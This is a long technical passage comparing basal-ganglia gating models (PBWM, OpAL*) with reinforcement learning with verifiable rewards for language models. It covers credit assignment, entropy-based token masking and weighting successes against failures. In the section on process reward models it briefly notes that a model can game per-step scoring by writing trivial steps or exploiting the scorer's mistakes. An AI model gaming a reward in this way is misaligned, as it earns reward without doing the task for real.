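With a learned baseline, the same reward should also have different effects after a period of high rewards than after a period of low ones. PVLV calculates the response to a cue by subtracting a slowly learned value from a quickly learned one. If a cue used to bring a reward of 1 and now brings 0.5, the fast value soon falls to 0.5 while the slow one stays near 1. The cue then causes a dip in dopamine, although it still predicts a reward. O'Reilly and colleagues explain that without the slow value, a familiar cue would keep reinforcing the same gating actions indefinitely.

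The recordings Mollick and colleagues cite give partial support. When rewards are uncertain, the dopamine response to an outcome adjusts to the range of outcomes that followed the cue in the past. This adjustment resembles GRPO's division by the standard deviation, except that the brain has to learn the range from earlier trials. It is evidence that past outcomes matter, but it concerns their spread more than their average.

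GRPO should show no such effect. Its formula guarantees the same advantages for the same eight responses and rewards, whatever rewards the model received earlier in training. PPO, GenAC and Single-stream Policy Optimization can show the effect because their baselines carry over information from earlier training. The prediction therefore fails for GRPO but not for language models in general.

Even with a learned baseline, how rich past rewards were may not change what a learner ends up preferring. If the learner in the letter task comes from a rich period and expects a reward of 1, storing the letter and answering correctly changes nothing, and only a wrong guess raises θ, by 0.5. If it comes from a poor period and expects 0.5, storing the letter raises θ by 0.25. The average update is 0.125 in both cases, although different trials produce it.

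The averages match because the learner gives positive and negative advantages equal weight. They need not match in a model such as OpAL*, which changes the balance between Go and NoGo according to its estimate of how rich in reward the environment is overall. With equal weights, the average drift towards storing would be the same after both periods, so an experimenter would have to measure the updates after individual outcomes to find a difference.

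## How credit for an outcome reaches individual steps

The advantage measures how well an attempt went as a whole. But an attempt consists of several gating decisions or thousands of tokens, some of which may have helped while others did nothing or did harm. Working out how much each one contributed is the credit assignment problem. The temporal half of the problem is finding which moment made the difference, and the structural half is finding which stripe, synapse or parameter should change. PBWM solves both halves approximately, while RLVR solves the structural half almost exactly but, in its usual form, does not address the temporal half.

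### Tags, cues and stripes

Soni and Frank rewarded their network only when it recalled a colour, several steps after it had stored that colour. One successful trial with two bars runs as follows:

1. A vertical red bar appears, and stripe 1 opens and stores red. The synapses that drove this decision keep a temporary mark, called a synaptic tag.
2. A horizontal green bar appears, and stripe 2 stores green. Its synapses keep tags too.
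3. A grey vertical bar asks for the first colour. The output gate of stripe 1 opens, and the network reports red.
4. The reward exceeds the expected reward, and the burst of dopamine strengthens the tagged Go synapses.

The tags work as an eligibility trace because they let a later signal act on an earlier decision. In versions of PBWM with the PVLV critic, the dopamine burst at a learned cue can also strengthen the decision to store, even before the model answers.

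O'Reilly and Frank's original model assigns structural credit by scaling the dopamine signal in each stripe by that stripe's own gating activity. A stripe that has just opened therefore learns more from a dopamine burst than one that stayed shut.

These solutions can still assign credit wrongly. Suppose that tags lose a fifth of their strength at each step and that the reward exceeds expectation by 0.4. The decision to store red, two steps back, receives 0.26 in credit. The decision to store green receives 0.32, although green played no part in the answer. Both decisions receive the right credit only over many trials, some of which ask for green and some for red.

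A failure can likewise weaken a sensible decision to store, which led some of Soni and Frank's networks to leave stripes empty. Failures are common at first because a network that gates at random rarely stores and reads correctly. With n stripes and N items, such a network keeps the first item and reads it out with probability ((n − 1)/n)^(N−1) × 1/n. For two items, that is 25 per cent with two stripes and 11 per cent with eight.

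### One advantage for every token

Pan and colleagues trace the credit assignment problem in RLVR to its single reward at the last token. For a prompt x and a response y, the update is

Δθ = η · A · Σ_t ∇θ log πθ(y_t | x, y_<t)

where y_<t is the text before token t. The advantage A stands outside the sum, so every token gets the same one.

The gradient inside the sum handles the structural half of credit assignment by giving the effect of every parameter on the log-probability of every token. Dopamine carries no such information about individual synapses, which is why PBWM needs tags and stripe-specific signals. The gradient does not, however, measure whether a token helped.

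Consider a model that has to share out pencils. Four boxes hold 12 pencils each, six pencils break, and seven children divide the rest equally. Suppose the model gets the multiplication right in five attempts out of eight, then the subtraction four times out of five, then the division half the time, and never recovers from a slip. It succeeds in 25 per cent of attempts. In one attempt it makes a slip in the division. A step's true credit is the change it makes in the chance of success:

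| Step | Chance before | Chance after | True credit | Advantage in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 12 = 48 | 0.25 | 0.40 | +0.15 | −0.25 |
| 48 − 6 = 42 | 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.10 | −0.25 |
| 42 ÷ 7 = 7 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.25 |

The advantages here omit GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Training penalises two good steps as heavily as the mistake that spoiled them, and it penalises the mistake only half as much as it should.

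Delay should also affect learning differently in PBWM and GRPO. If an experimenter adds distractors between storage and recall, the tags fade, and PBWM should learn more slowly what to store unless a cue triggers dopamine earlier. GRPO gives every step equal credit, so irrelevant text between a good step and the answer doesn't change the step's advantage, at least in versions that don't divide by length.

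### Why most of the error averages out

In other attempts, the model gets both the multiplication and the answer right. Of all attempts that begin with the correct 48, 40 per cent succeed, each with an advantage of +0.75, and 60 per cent fail, each with an advantage of −0.25. The average advantage is +0.15, exactly the true credit of that step.

This agreement holds in general. In *CreditFilter*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove that the true credits of all tokens add up to the reward minus the initial chance of success, and that each token's credit averages zero given the text before it. The shared advantage therefore contains a token's own credit plus the credits of all the other tokens. Credits from earlier tokens were fixed before the model chose this one, so they act like a constant baseline. Credits from later tokens average zero whichever token the model chose. Both drop out of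 the average update, which is why the average push on the two filler words was zero.

Coarse credit points in the right direction on average, but it is noisy, so small improvements take many trials to learn. Suppose a model chooses between two phrasings at even odds, and one of them raises the chance of success from 45 to 55 per cent. With η = 1, each trial pushes θ up or down by about 0.25, while the average push towards the better phrasing is only 0.025. If the odds stayed even, the accumulated signal would take about 100 trials to match the typical size of the accumulated noise, and 400 to be twice as large. If the better phrasing instead raised success from 25 to 75 per cent, the signal would match the noise after about four trials.

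The cancellation fails if the weight of an update depends on what the model writes next. For example, GRPO divides each response's loss by its length, so after an error that makes the final answer wrong, a longer continuation reduces the penalty on that error. Because tokens share parameters, an update that changes the probability of a useful token can also change the probability of a useless one in a similar context.

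### Scoring steps and resampling from them

A process reward model is a learned model that scores each step of a solution, so the reward arrives at the end of every step. In the pencil problem, an accurate model would give the first two steps high scores and the division a low one.

A correct step doesn't necessarily deserve credit for the outcome. Copying out the question, for example, is correct but doesn't make success more likely. If training scores steps for correctness and adds up the scores, a model can get a higher total reward by writing many trivial steps. It may also learn to exploit the scoring model's mistakes.

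VinePPO estimates credit without a learned value model. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes how it samples several continuations from a point in the chain of thought and uses the share that succeed as the value of that point. In its own study, VinePPO beat the PPO baselines on two math benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH.

Resampling takes a lot of compute, however. With eight continuations before the multiplication and eight after it, the standard error of the step's estimated credit would be about 0.23, larger than the credit itself. Even at that precision, a chain of 50 steps would need around 400 extra continuations. Zhao and colleagues note that methods with one advantage per response have largely replaced process reward models and resampling, as well as critics.

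### Updating only the uncertain tokens

A cheaper approach keeps the single advantage but applies it to fewer tokens. It relies on entropy, which measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are:

H = −Σ_j p_j log p_j

Entropy is zero when one next token has all the probability, and 0.69 when two are equally likely. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured it for more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote on competition problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and 20 per cent exceeded 0.672. The high-entropy tokens were typically words such as "however", "suppose" and "since", while the low-entropy ones were typically word endings and parts of formulas.

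Wang and colleagues then trained three base models with DAPO, once on all tokens and once on only the 20 per cent with the highest entropy in each batch. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over 16 attempts per problem.

| Base model | AIME 2024, all tokens | AIME 2024, top 20% | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 | 34.6 | 25.4 | 26.3 |
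| Qwen3-14B | 45.2 | 50.4 | 38.1 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8 | 63.5 | 45.6 | 56.7 |

Training only on the other 80 per cent of tokens made performance much worse. An 11-point gain on an AIME is little more than three problems, so the larger models' gains are less impressive than they look.

Ordinary training already changes uncertain tokens most. As in the letter task, the update to a chosen token contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This factor is 0.5 when p is 50 per cent and 0.001 when p is 99.9 per cent. In a small test on 2,048 token positions, *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that the 10 per cent with the highest entropy accounted for 70 per cent of the change that reinforcement learning had made. Tokens with the same advantage therefore receive updates of very different sizes, and a mask mainly removes many small ones.

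Entropy is still only a proxy for importance. A model may hesitate between "so" and "thus" when nothing depends on the choice. Zhao and colleagues define a better measure, the forking value, as the variance of the chance of success over the possible next tokens. It is the product of two factors:

ν = C · κ, where C = 1 − Σ_j p_j²

C is the probability that two independent draws would give different tokens, and κ measures how much such a difference affects the chance of success. If a model chooses one token 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, and these lead to success 50 and 30 per cent of the time respectively, then C is 0.48, κ is 0.02 and ν is about 0.01. If the choice were between "so" and "thus", C could be just as high, but κ would be zero.

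The expected forking values along a response add up to the variance of the reward. In the pencil problem, that variance is 0.1875. The multiplication accounts for 20 per cent of it, the subtraction for 13 per cent and the division for 67 per cent. Zhao and colleagues measured the distribution in real text by sampling continuations after alternative tokens in responses from Qwen3-8B-Base. In correct responses, credit was concentrated in the most uncertain tokens. The most uncertain tenth held half of the forking value and the most uncertain fifth held 68 per cent, leaving almost a third in the remaining tokens.

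Their training method weights each token by its entropy rank within its response. The weight halves with every 10 per cent of the ranking in correct responses and every 14 per cent in wrong ones, but tokens in correct responses never get a weight below 0.1. They also reran the 80/20 rule. All runs in the table started from Qwen3-8B-Base and used the same order of training problems. MATH500 is a set of 500 easier problems.

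| Tokens that training updated | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, equally (DAPO) | 83.0 | 24.4 | 17.7 |
| Top 20% of the batch, with Wang and colleagues' script | 82.7 | 30.2 | 23.6 |
| Top 20% of the batch, with the DAPO run's settings | 74.1 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Top 20% of each response, with the DAPO run's settings | 82.5 | 32.2 | 26.3 |
| All, weighted by rank in each response (CreditFilter) | 87.6 | 33.8 | 27.7 |

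The 80/20 rule thus helped or hurt depending on the settings and on how the program ranked the tokens. Zhao and colleagues explain that when the program ranks all the tokens in a batch together, long, uncertain wrong responses keep most of their tokens, while short, confident correct ones can lose all of theirs.

Over three training runs, CreditFilter scored 7.7 points higher than DAPO on MATH500 and 10.5 and 9.1 points higher on the two AIME tests. Its responses were longer, so it trained on 2.1 times as many tokens, but it kept its lead when Zhao and colleagues compared the methods at equal numbers of training tokens. When they assigned the tokens' ranks at random, AIME 2024 accuracy fell to 25.5 per cent, close to DAPO's, so the ranking mattered. The evidence comes from one base model, and most comparisons use a single run each.

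Other work complicates the idea that only a few tokens are decisive. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) cites a warning that most high-entropy tokens are not planning tokens. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) found that high-entropy tokens cluster in narrow stretches of a solution, so several may belong to one decision. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), which ranks tokens by how widely the model spreads its attention, found useful gradient across the whole range. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) warns that too much emphasis on improbable tokens can destabilise training.

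*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) points out that confident tokens can also be wrong. If the model wrote 42 ÷ 7 = 7 with near certainty, a mask that skips confident tokens would leave the error unpenalized. Giving every token equal credit would do little better, because the model would almost never write 6 instead, so there would be almost no correct attempts to compare with the wrong ones.

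### Does coarse credit breed superstition?

In PBWM, a success can reinforce whatever gating actions happened to accompany it. B. F. Skinner described a similar effect in 1948, after giving hungry pigeons food at fixed intervals regardless of what they did. Most developed rituals, such as turning in circles, and he argued that the food had reinforced whatever they happened to be doing, though later researchers disputed this explanation. Soni and Frank observed PBWM networks that, after succeeding with one stripe, also opened it for other colours, overwriting its content while another stripe was empty. Some networks with eight stripes copied one colour into several of them and then overwrote most of the copies with the next colour, a strategy that persisted because it sometimes worked.

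If every token a language model produces shares in the reward, the model might also pick up rituals, such as a stock opening or a check of an answer that was never in doubt. Calculating the effect of noise suggests that this depends heavily on the learning rate. Moving θ from 0 to 1 raises an option's probability from 50 to 73 per cent. The table shows roughly how many trials that takes if each update stays at its initial size.

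| Learning rate η | Phrase that raises success by 10 points | Phrase with no effect, by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 trials | 16 trials |
| 0.01 | 4,000 trials | 160,000 trials |

A learner that makes large updates can pick up a useless habit from chance rewards before it discovers a useful one. Making small updates and averaging over many samples lets it find the useful habit long before chance rewards establish a useless one. Developers train reasoning models with small updates and thousands of rollouts, so purely superstitious habits should be much weaker in them than in an animal that learns from a few dozen trials.

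Many habits that look superstitious may also help the model reach correct answers. Every later token depends on the opening, so if "Let me set up an equation" tends to precede careful algebra in the pretraining data, writing it can make careful algebra more likely. A check that rescues one solution in twenty raises the chance of success by five percentage points. If the reward depends only on the answer, the check incurs no penalty, even when it takes 1,000 tokens. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty for length began only beyond 16,384 tokens. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* cites a study in which suppressing the word "wait" shortened responses but reduced accuracy, which suggests that the word helps.

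When Wang and colleagues concentrated credit on uncertain tokens, the average response grew by 37 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter model, 61 per cent for the 14-billion-parameter model and 24 per cent for the largest. Responses should have become shorter if equal credit were the main cause of padding. This is only moderate evidence against the superstition account, because words that introduce a check are often uncertain themselves and so still receive credit.

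The low-entropy tokens that the mask ignores also include useful routines. When Zhao and colleagues reran the method with the highest-entropy 20 per cent of tokens in each response, the model reached the length limit without answering in 26 per cent of its AIME 2024 attempts at the end of training, compared with 5 per cent for DAPO. They suggest that such masks remove the small updates on tokens that close the reasoning and state the answer.

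The model may have written chains with little causal importance, like those Yu and colleagues found, before training, and training may never have discouraged them, so they don't prove superstition either. A ritual that training produced by chance should differ from one training run to the next. An experimenter could train the same model many times with different random seeds, record which openings and checks become common, and compare the success rates of continuations sampled with and without each one. A habit that appears in every run and raises success is a skill, while one that varies from run to run and has no effect on success would be a superstition. Superstitions should become more common with a higher learning rate or fewer rollouts per update.

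## Separate pathways for good and bad outcomes and the signed update

The learner in the letter task keeps one number for storing a letter, which rises after a good outcome and falls after a bad one. The striatum has two sets of synapses for each action, one on Go neurons and one on NoGo neurons, and dopamine changes them in opposite directions. In *Opponent Actor Learning (OpAL)*, Collins and Frank argued in 2014 that the two sets come to hold different information, so a single number could not replace both. OpAL models choices between outward actions, but the argument also bears on gating because PBWM's gates depend on the same two pathways.

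### Two actors and one critic

OpAL has a critic, which learns the expected reward V(a) of each action, and two actors. One actor holds a weight G(a) for the benefits of the action and represents the Go pathway. The other holds a weight N(a) for its costs and represents the NoGo pathway. After the learner takes action a and receives reward R, the model makes these updates:

δ = R − V(a)

V(a) ← V(a) + α_C δ

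G(a) ← G(a) + α_G G(a) δ

N(a) ← N(a) − α_N N(a) δ

The three α's are learning rates. A "cost" here is any outcome worse than the critic expected, such as a missing reward. A separate rule turns the weights into a choice:

Act(a) = β(1 + ρ) G(a) − β(1 − ρ) N(a)

p(a) = exp(Act(a)) / Σ_i exp(Act(i))

β sets how consistently the model picks the action with the highest value, and ρ represents the level of dopamine at the moment of choice. When ρ is positive, benefits count for more than costs, and when it is negative, costs count for more.

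Each actor's update is multiplied by its current weight. If G and N both start at 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, an error of +1 raises G to 1.1 and lowers N to 0.9. An error of −1 then lowers G by a tenth of its value and raises N by a tenth of its value, so both end at 0.99. A single preference that moved by +0.1 and then by −0.1 would instead return to its starting point. The multiplication models how a synapse changes more when the receiving neuron is active, and a strong synapse makes that neuron more active.

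Because of this factor, the two actors specialise. Suppose one action has produced ten errors of +1 and another has produced eight. Their G weights are 2.59 and 2.14, and their N weights are 0.35 and 0.43. G separates the two good actions by 0.45, and N separates them by 0.08. For two actions with ten and eight errors of −1, the G and N weights swap, so N separates them better. The table shows how ρ changes the difference in Act between the better and the worse action of each pair, with β = 1.

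| ρ | Two good actions | Two bad actions |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.35 |

Without the factor, the second actor would be redundant. If errors have added x to G and subtracted x from N, then Act is 2β(x + ρ). Dopamine then adds the same amount, 2βρ, to every action's value, so it doesn't affect the choice between them.

People with Parkinson's disease, who have too little dopamine, show the pattern in the table. They are better at telling apart options that rarely bring reward when they are off medication, and options that often bring reward when they are on it. These results could come from effects on learning or on choice, and Collins and Frank cite evidence for both. In mice, stimulating Go neurons just after an action made the animals repeat it, and stimulating NoGo neurons made them avoid it. Stimulation during the choice also shifted what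 the mice chose. In one experiment, medication taken only after learning still improved patients' choices between rewarding options.

### Weights that decay

In the example with one good and one bad error, both weights lost 1 per cent. Each such pair multiplies a weight by (1 + αδ)(1 − αδ) = 1 − α²δ², which is always less than 1. After 100 pairs, both weights are down to 37 per cent of their starting values, and in the long run they approach zero. The problem is worst once the critic is accurate, because errors then keep averaging out to zero.

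Jaskir and Frank, in *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency for learning*, credit this criticism to Möller and Bogacz. Möller and Bogacz (2019), in *Learning the payoffs and costs of actions*, use different rules:

ΔG = α f(δ) − λG

ΔN = α f(−δ) − λN

The function f leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones, so a bad outcome raises N more than it lowers G. The decay term λ stops both weights from growing without limit. When a cost of 20 and a payoff of 20 alternate, as when a rat works to press a lever and then gets food, G and N each settle near 20. The weights then represent the actual payoff and cost, which OpAL's weights never do.

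Jaskir and Frank keep the original factor and add two corrections in a new version, OpAL*. The first divides each error by the range of possible rewards. The second lowers the actors' learning rate as the model becomes more certain of how rich in reward its surroundings are. To measure this, OpAL* has what they call a meta-critic, which counts rewards and missed rewards over all actions together and holds a probability distribution over the overall reward rate. The learning rate is

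α_t = α / (1 + 1/(T · var))

where var is the variance of that distribution and T is a constant. If T is 10 and the distribution starts out uniform, the actors begin at 45 per cent of α. After 50 rewards and 50 missed rewards, they are at 2.4 per cent. With α = 0.1, a pair of opposite errors of size 1 then costs a weight less than one part in 100,000. In simulations the weights kept the actions in the right order for 1,000 trials.

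### Costs count for more when reward is scarce

OpAL* also uses the meta-critic to set dopamine at the moment of choice, ρ. The rule is ρ = k(m − 0.5), where m is the estimated reward rate and k is a constant. In the main simulations, this rule applies only when m is at least one standard deviation from 0.5, and ρ is otherwise zero.

The rule addresses a problem many learners have when reward is scarce. If one action is rewarded 30 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, a learner that starts with moderate expectations tries the better action, usually gets no reward, and lowers its estimate until it falls below the estimate for the untried action. It then switches, usually goes unrewarded again, and switches back. When the actions are rewarded 80 and 70 per cent of the time, the same learner can find the better one and stay with it.

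Jaskir and Frank simulated both cases with two to six actions. OpAL* did better than a version with ρ fixed at zero and a version without the weight factor, although the version without the weight factor caught up after 1,000 trials in the simplest case with scarce reward. When reward was scarce, OpAL*'s lead over the version with fixed ρ roughly doubled between two and six actions. OpAL* also did better than two standard algorithms that estimate the value of each action, one of which deliberately tries out uncertain options. These results come from simulations by the model's developers, and the standard algorithms differ from policy-gradient methods such as GRPO, which adjust preferences directly, as OpAL* does. The closest thing to those methods in the study is the version without the weight factor.

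Evidence from rats is harder to explain with a single set of weights. The animals chose between a certain small reward and a gamble with the same average payoff. Their NoGo neurons were more active after a lost gamble. When experimenters stimulated these neurons during the choice, risk-seeking rats gambled less, but risk-averse rats did not change. A learner with one value per action could respond to low dopamine by choosing more randomly, but this would make risk-averse rats gamble more. OpAL* fits the results better, though not perfectly, since it predicts less gambling in both groups, with a larger drop in the risk-seeking one.

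In Möller and Bogacz's model, the G weights separate actions best when reward is scarce, so dopamine would need to rise in poor environments, but Jaskir and Frank cite recordings in which it rises in rich ones.

### Which neurons a bad outcome changes

OpAL updates only the weights of the action that the learner took. A synapse in the striatum receives no direct information about which action that was. Experiments show that a Go synapse grows stronger if its neuron was active before a rise in dopamine, and a NoGo synapse does so if its neuron was active before a dip.

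In the traditional picture, when an animal chooses to turn left rather than right, the Go neurons for left and the NoGo neurons for right are active. This is a problem if the left turn ends badly. The resulting dip in dopamine strengthens the active NoGo synapses, which suppress turning right, so the animal becomes more likely to repeat the left turn that just failed.

The learning comes out right if, after the choice, a signal about the chosen action excites both its Go and its NoGo neurons. A dip then strengthens the NoGo synapses for left. Let y_G and y_N be the activity of the two groups of neurons for one action. If activity is proportional to the strength of the synapses, the measured rules give

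Δ(y_G − y_N) ∝ δ (y_G + y_N)

The animal's choice depends on the difference in activity between the two groups, while learning depends on the sum, so a signal that raises both equally affects what the animal learns without changing what it chooses. In simulations of a task with two cues, networks without this signal learned when correct choices were rewarded but failed when the only feedback was punishment for errors, whereas networks with it learned in both cases.

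Recordings from freely moving mice fit this account. Just before a movement, the Go neurons associated with it were more active than usual and the NoGo neurons were less active. After the movement began, activity rose in both groups. No one yet knows where the signal would come from, how it would reach the right neurons, or why its own synapses would escape the same learning rules.

A language model has no such problem, because the gradient already assigns each update to the right parameters.

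### One set of weights, pushed up or down

RLVR uses the same parameters for good and bad outcomes, and only the sign of the advantage differs. Before a model draws a token, it gives each token v a score z_v, and the probabilities π_v come from these scores in the same way as p(a) comes from Act(a). If the model emits token y and the response gets advantage A, the policy-gradient rule changes the scores as follows, when it acts on them directly:

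Δz_y = ηA(1 − π_y)

Δz_v = −ηA π_v for every other token v

When the advantage is negative, the update lowers the emitted token's score and raises each other token's score in proportion to its own current probability.

| Token | Before | After an advantage of −1 for token A | After an advantage of +1 for token B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
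| D | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Punishing A moves most of its lost probability to B and very little to D, because the model's prior, meaning its probabilities before the update, determines where the lost probability goes. If C is also a correct continuation, punishing A makes C more likely, while rewarding B makes C less likely.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) derives this pattern with an extra factor of π_y, because it takes the gradient of the probability instead of its logarithm. It also points out that the factor 1 − π_y protects the correct grammar in a wrong solution by keeping updates to near-certain tokens small.

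### Training on failures alone

Zhu and colleagues tested whether a model can learn from its failures alone. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight responses to each, and updated it on only the correct responses, only the wrong ones, or both. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k sampled responses solves. The table gives the percentages for k = 1 and k = 256.

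| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, successes weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on failures alone came within a point of PPO and GRPO on single attempts at MATH, and it kept the untrained model's ability to solve a problem at least once in 256 attempts. Training on successes alone lowered the 256-attempt score by almost six points. On AIME 2025, the differences at 256 attempts were four problems at most. Policy entropy stayed close to the untrained model's when training used only failures and fell quickly when it used only successes. With a second model, Qwen3-4B, training on failures alone again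 did about as well as GRPO, while training on successes alone brought no improvement.

These differences are puzzling because the two kinds of training have the same goal in theory. Training on successes alone raises the total probability of correct responses, and training on failures alone lowers the total probability of wrong ones. The two totals add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount. In terms of the letter task, successes alone correspond to a baseline of 0 and failures alone to a baseline of 1, and a baseline doesn't change the average update.

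The differences must therefore come from how training estimates and applies its updates. Eight responses are a tiny sample of what a model could write, so an update on successes raises the probability of the few correct solutions that were sampled and lowers that of the alternatives, including other correct ones. Zhu and colleagues also took several steps on each batch, limited the size of each step, and divided by response length, and any of these can make the averages differ. The gradient for a single token explains what one update does, but it doesn't by itself explain why the effects fail to cancel over thousands of updates.

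The advantage of failures is also less general than the first results suggested. Zhu and colleagues report that performance declined when they trained on failures for hundreds of steps. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison in December of that year with three models and DAPO as the standard method:

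- Qwen2.5-7B-Math improved with either kind of response alone, but less than with both.
- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to reason from examples by DeepSeek-R1, got worse with either kind alone.
- Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress on failures alone and eventually produced garbled text. On successes alone, it learned to guess answers without working them out.

Tang and colleagues attribute the garbled text to repeated penalties, which keep moving probability from likely tokens to unlikely ones. In the four-token example, even D gains a little probability with each penalty.

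They then varied the balance on Qwen2.5-7B-Math by multiplying the advantages of correct or wrong responses by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5. Only the ratio between the two seemed to matter, and the best results on new problems came when correct responses had half the weight of wrong ones. Halving that weight is equivalent to setting the baseline, the expected success rate, too high. For a problem that the model solves 25 per cent of the time, it has the same effect as a baseline of 40 per cent, apart from the overall size of the updates. The weight of 0.1 that Zhu and colleagues gave to successes corresponds to a baseline of 91 per cent on every problem. Both of these inaccurate baselines worked better than the accurate one in their tests.

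A single ratio may still be too crude. A3PO, another method by Tang and colleagues, gives extra weight to the advantages of unlikely tokens in correct responses and likely tokens in wrong ones. Both changes preserve alternatives. The extra weight fades during training because keeping it too long caused performance to collapse. Averaged over five benchmarks, A3PO scored 3.3 to 4.6 points higher than DAPO on the three models.

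### One success in eight attempts

When one response in eight is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65 and each failure −0.38, and uses these values for learning. OpAL* puts more weight on costs when reward is scarce, but it does so through the dopamine level ρ, which governs choice, so this only seems to be the opposite of what GRPO does.

Both systems' learning rules give a rare success the same weight relative to a failure. A critic whose reward estimate is 0.125 produces an error of +0.875 after a success and −0.125 after a failure. The sizes of these errors have a ratio of seven to one, as do those of GRPO's two advantages. Failures count for more before the critic is accurate. If its estimate is still 0.5, both errors are 0.5 in size, and the seven failures for every success quickly build up the N weight. OpAL* uses this early phase, in which the estimated costs of different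 actions diverge.

The systems differ at the moment of choice. If the meta-critic starts from a uniform distribution, one success in eight gives an estimated reward rate of 0.2. With k = 1, ρ is then −0.3, so the model multiplies costs by 1.3β and benefits by 0.7β. This doesn't change the weights, and a run of successes would shift the balance back.

A language model has no such control, because training has already merged the effects of successes and failures into one score per token. Developers can change the sampling temperature, but this divides every score by the same number, so it only makes the choice more or less random. Jaskir and Frank tested a version of their model in which dopamine changed only the overall randomness of choices, and it did worse than OpAL* in rich environments and learned more slowly in poor ones.

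A developer could try to build the missing control by training one copy of a model on successes and another on failures, then adding their scores with weights that depend on the problem's difficulty. This could help only if the copies learned different things. They might be nearly redundant, like OpAL's actors without the weight factor, because the two kinds of training have the same average update. However, the differences that Zhu and colleagues found in pass@256 suggest that the copies would not be identical.

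### Tuning gains and losses separately

The general prediction that the balance between gains and losses affects learning transfers to language models, where changing the ratio altered diversity, response length and accuracy. This is weak support for the striatal models, however, because changing the baseline of any policy-gradient learner can have similar effects. The more specific prediction that one set of weights will specialise in good options and another in bad ones cannot apply to a model with a single set. Predictions about dopamine at the moment of choice cannot apply to such a model either.

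Gating models also predict whether successes or failures should have more weight. In Soni and Frank's simulations, the network did best on the harder memory tasks when dopamine bursts had somewhat more effect than dips, because successes were rare. The language models did best when failures had more weight. A likely reason is that Soni and Frank's network started from random weights, so a failure gave it no indication of what to do instead. When a pretrained model lowers the probability of a wrong token, that probability shifts to other tokens that its prior makes plausible.

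If this explanation is right, models with the best priors should benefit most from training on failures. The evidence is mixed. Zhu and colleagues suspect their results depend on the Qwen models' strong mathematical training. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was already the best at mathematics of Tang and colleagues' three models, and training on failures alone still damaged it.

Researchers could separate the effect of the prior from the effect of rare success by grouping the training problems according to how often the model solves them and finding the best ratio for each group. The gating simulations predict that rarer successes need more weight, beyond the increase GRPO's formula already provides. Tang and colleagues applied each ratio to all problems at once, so their best value of 0.5 could be an average over groups that need different ratios.

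## Selecting among cortical proposals and sharpening a pretrained model

When training penalises one token, the pretrained model's prior determines which others gain probability. The prior also determines which correct answers the model writes, and a reward for success can only reinforce answers that occur. Gating models of the brain give the cortex a similar role. The cortex supplies candidate contents, and reward, through dopamine, trains the basal ganglia to pass or block them.

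Some researchers make a parallel claim about RLVR: that it mostly makes likely what the pretrained model, or base model, could already write. An imaginary training method that only selects makes this claim precise. Let π₀(y | x) be the probability that the base model writes response y to problem x, let r(y) be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and let p(x) be the base model's success rate. The method would end at

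π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · r(y) / p(x)

In the ideal case, wrong responses disappear and correct ones keep their relative proportions. If the base model writes only two correct solutions, one 6 per cent of the time and the other 2 per cent, the trained model writes them 75 and 25 per cent of the time. A solution with zero probability stays at zero. Real training could depart from this ideal by adding solutions that the base model never writes or by losing some that it does.

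### Thought Markov decision processes

The strongest formal argument that starting proposals matter comes from Hanna and Corrado. A Markov decision process is the standard description of a reinforcement learning task, with states, actions, rewards and a discount factor. Their thought Markov decision process adds a set of thought states. At each step the learner takes one of two kinds of action:

- An environment action can change the environment state s and bring reward, but leaves the thought state τ as it was.
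- A thought action changes τ, but leaves s as it was and brings no reward.

The policy depends on both the state s and the thought state τ, so each thought state activates a different sub-policy. In a language model, the thought state is the text that the checker ignores when it scores the answer.

An optimal policy never takes a thought action. If it took k of them before acting, discounting would multiply the value of what followed by γ^k, and the learner could have received the full value by acting immediately. Thinking can therefore be useful only while the policy is imperfect.

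Hanna and Corrado analyse this case with policy iteration, an idealised algorithm that calculates the value of the current policy everywhere and then switches to the best-looking action in each state. The values of an environment action a and a thought action c are:

q(s, τ, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[v(s′, τ)]

q(s, τ, c) = γ v(s, τ′)

Here τ′ is the thought state that c leads to. If the algorithm replaces an environment action with c, then γv(s, τ′) must be greater than v(s, τ), the value of the replaced action. Since γ is at most 1 and rewards are never negative, v(s, τ′) must also be greater than v(s, τ). Policy improvement therefore selects a thought only if it leads to a state from which the existing policy already does better.

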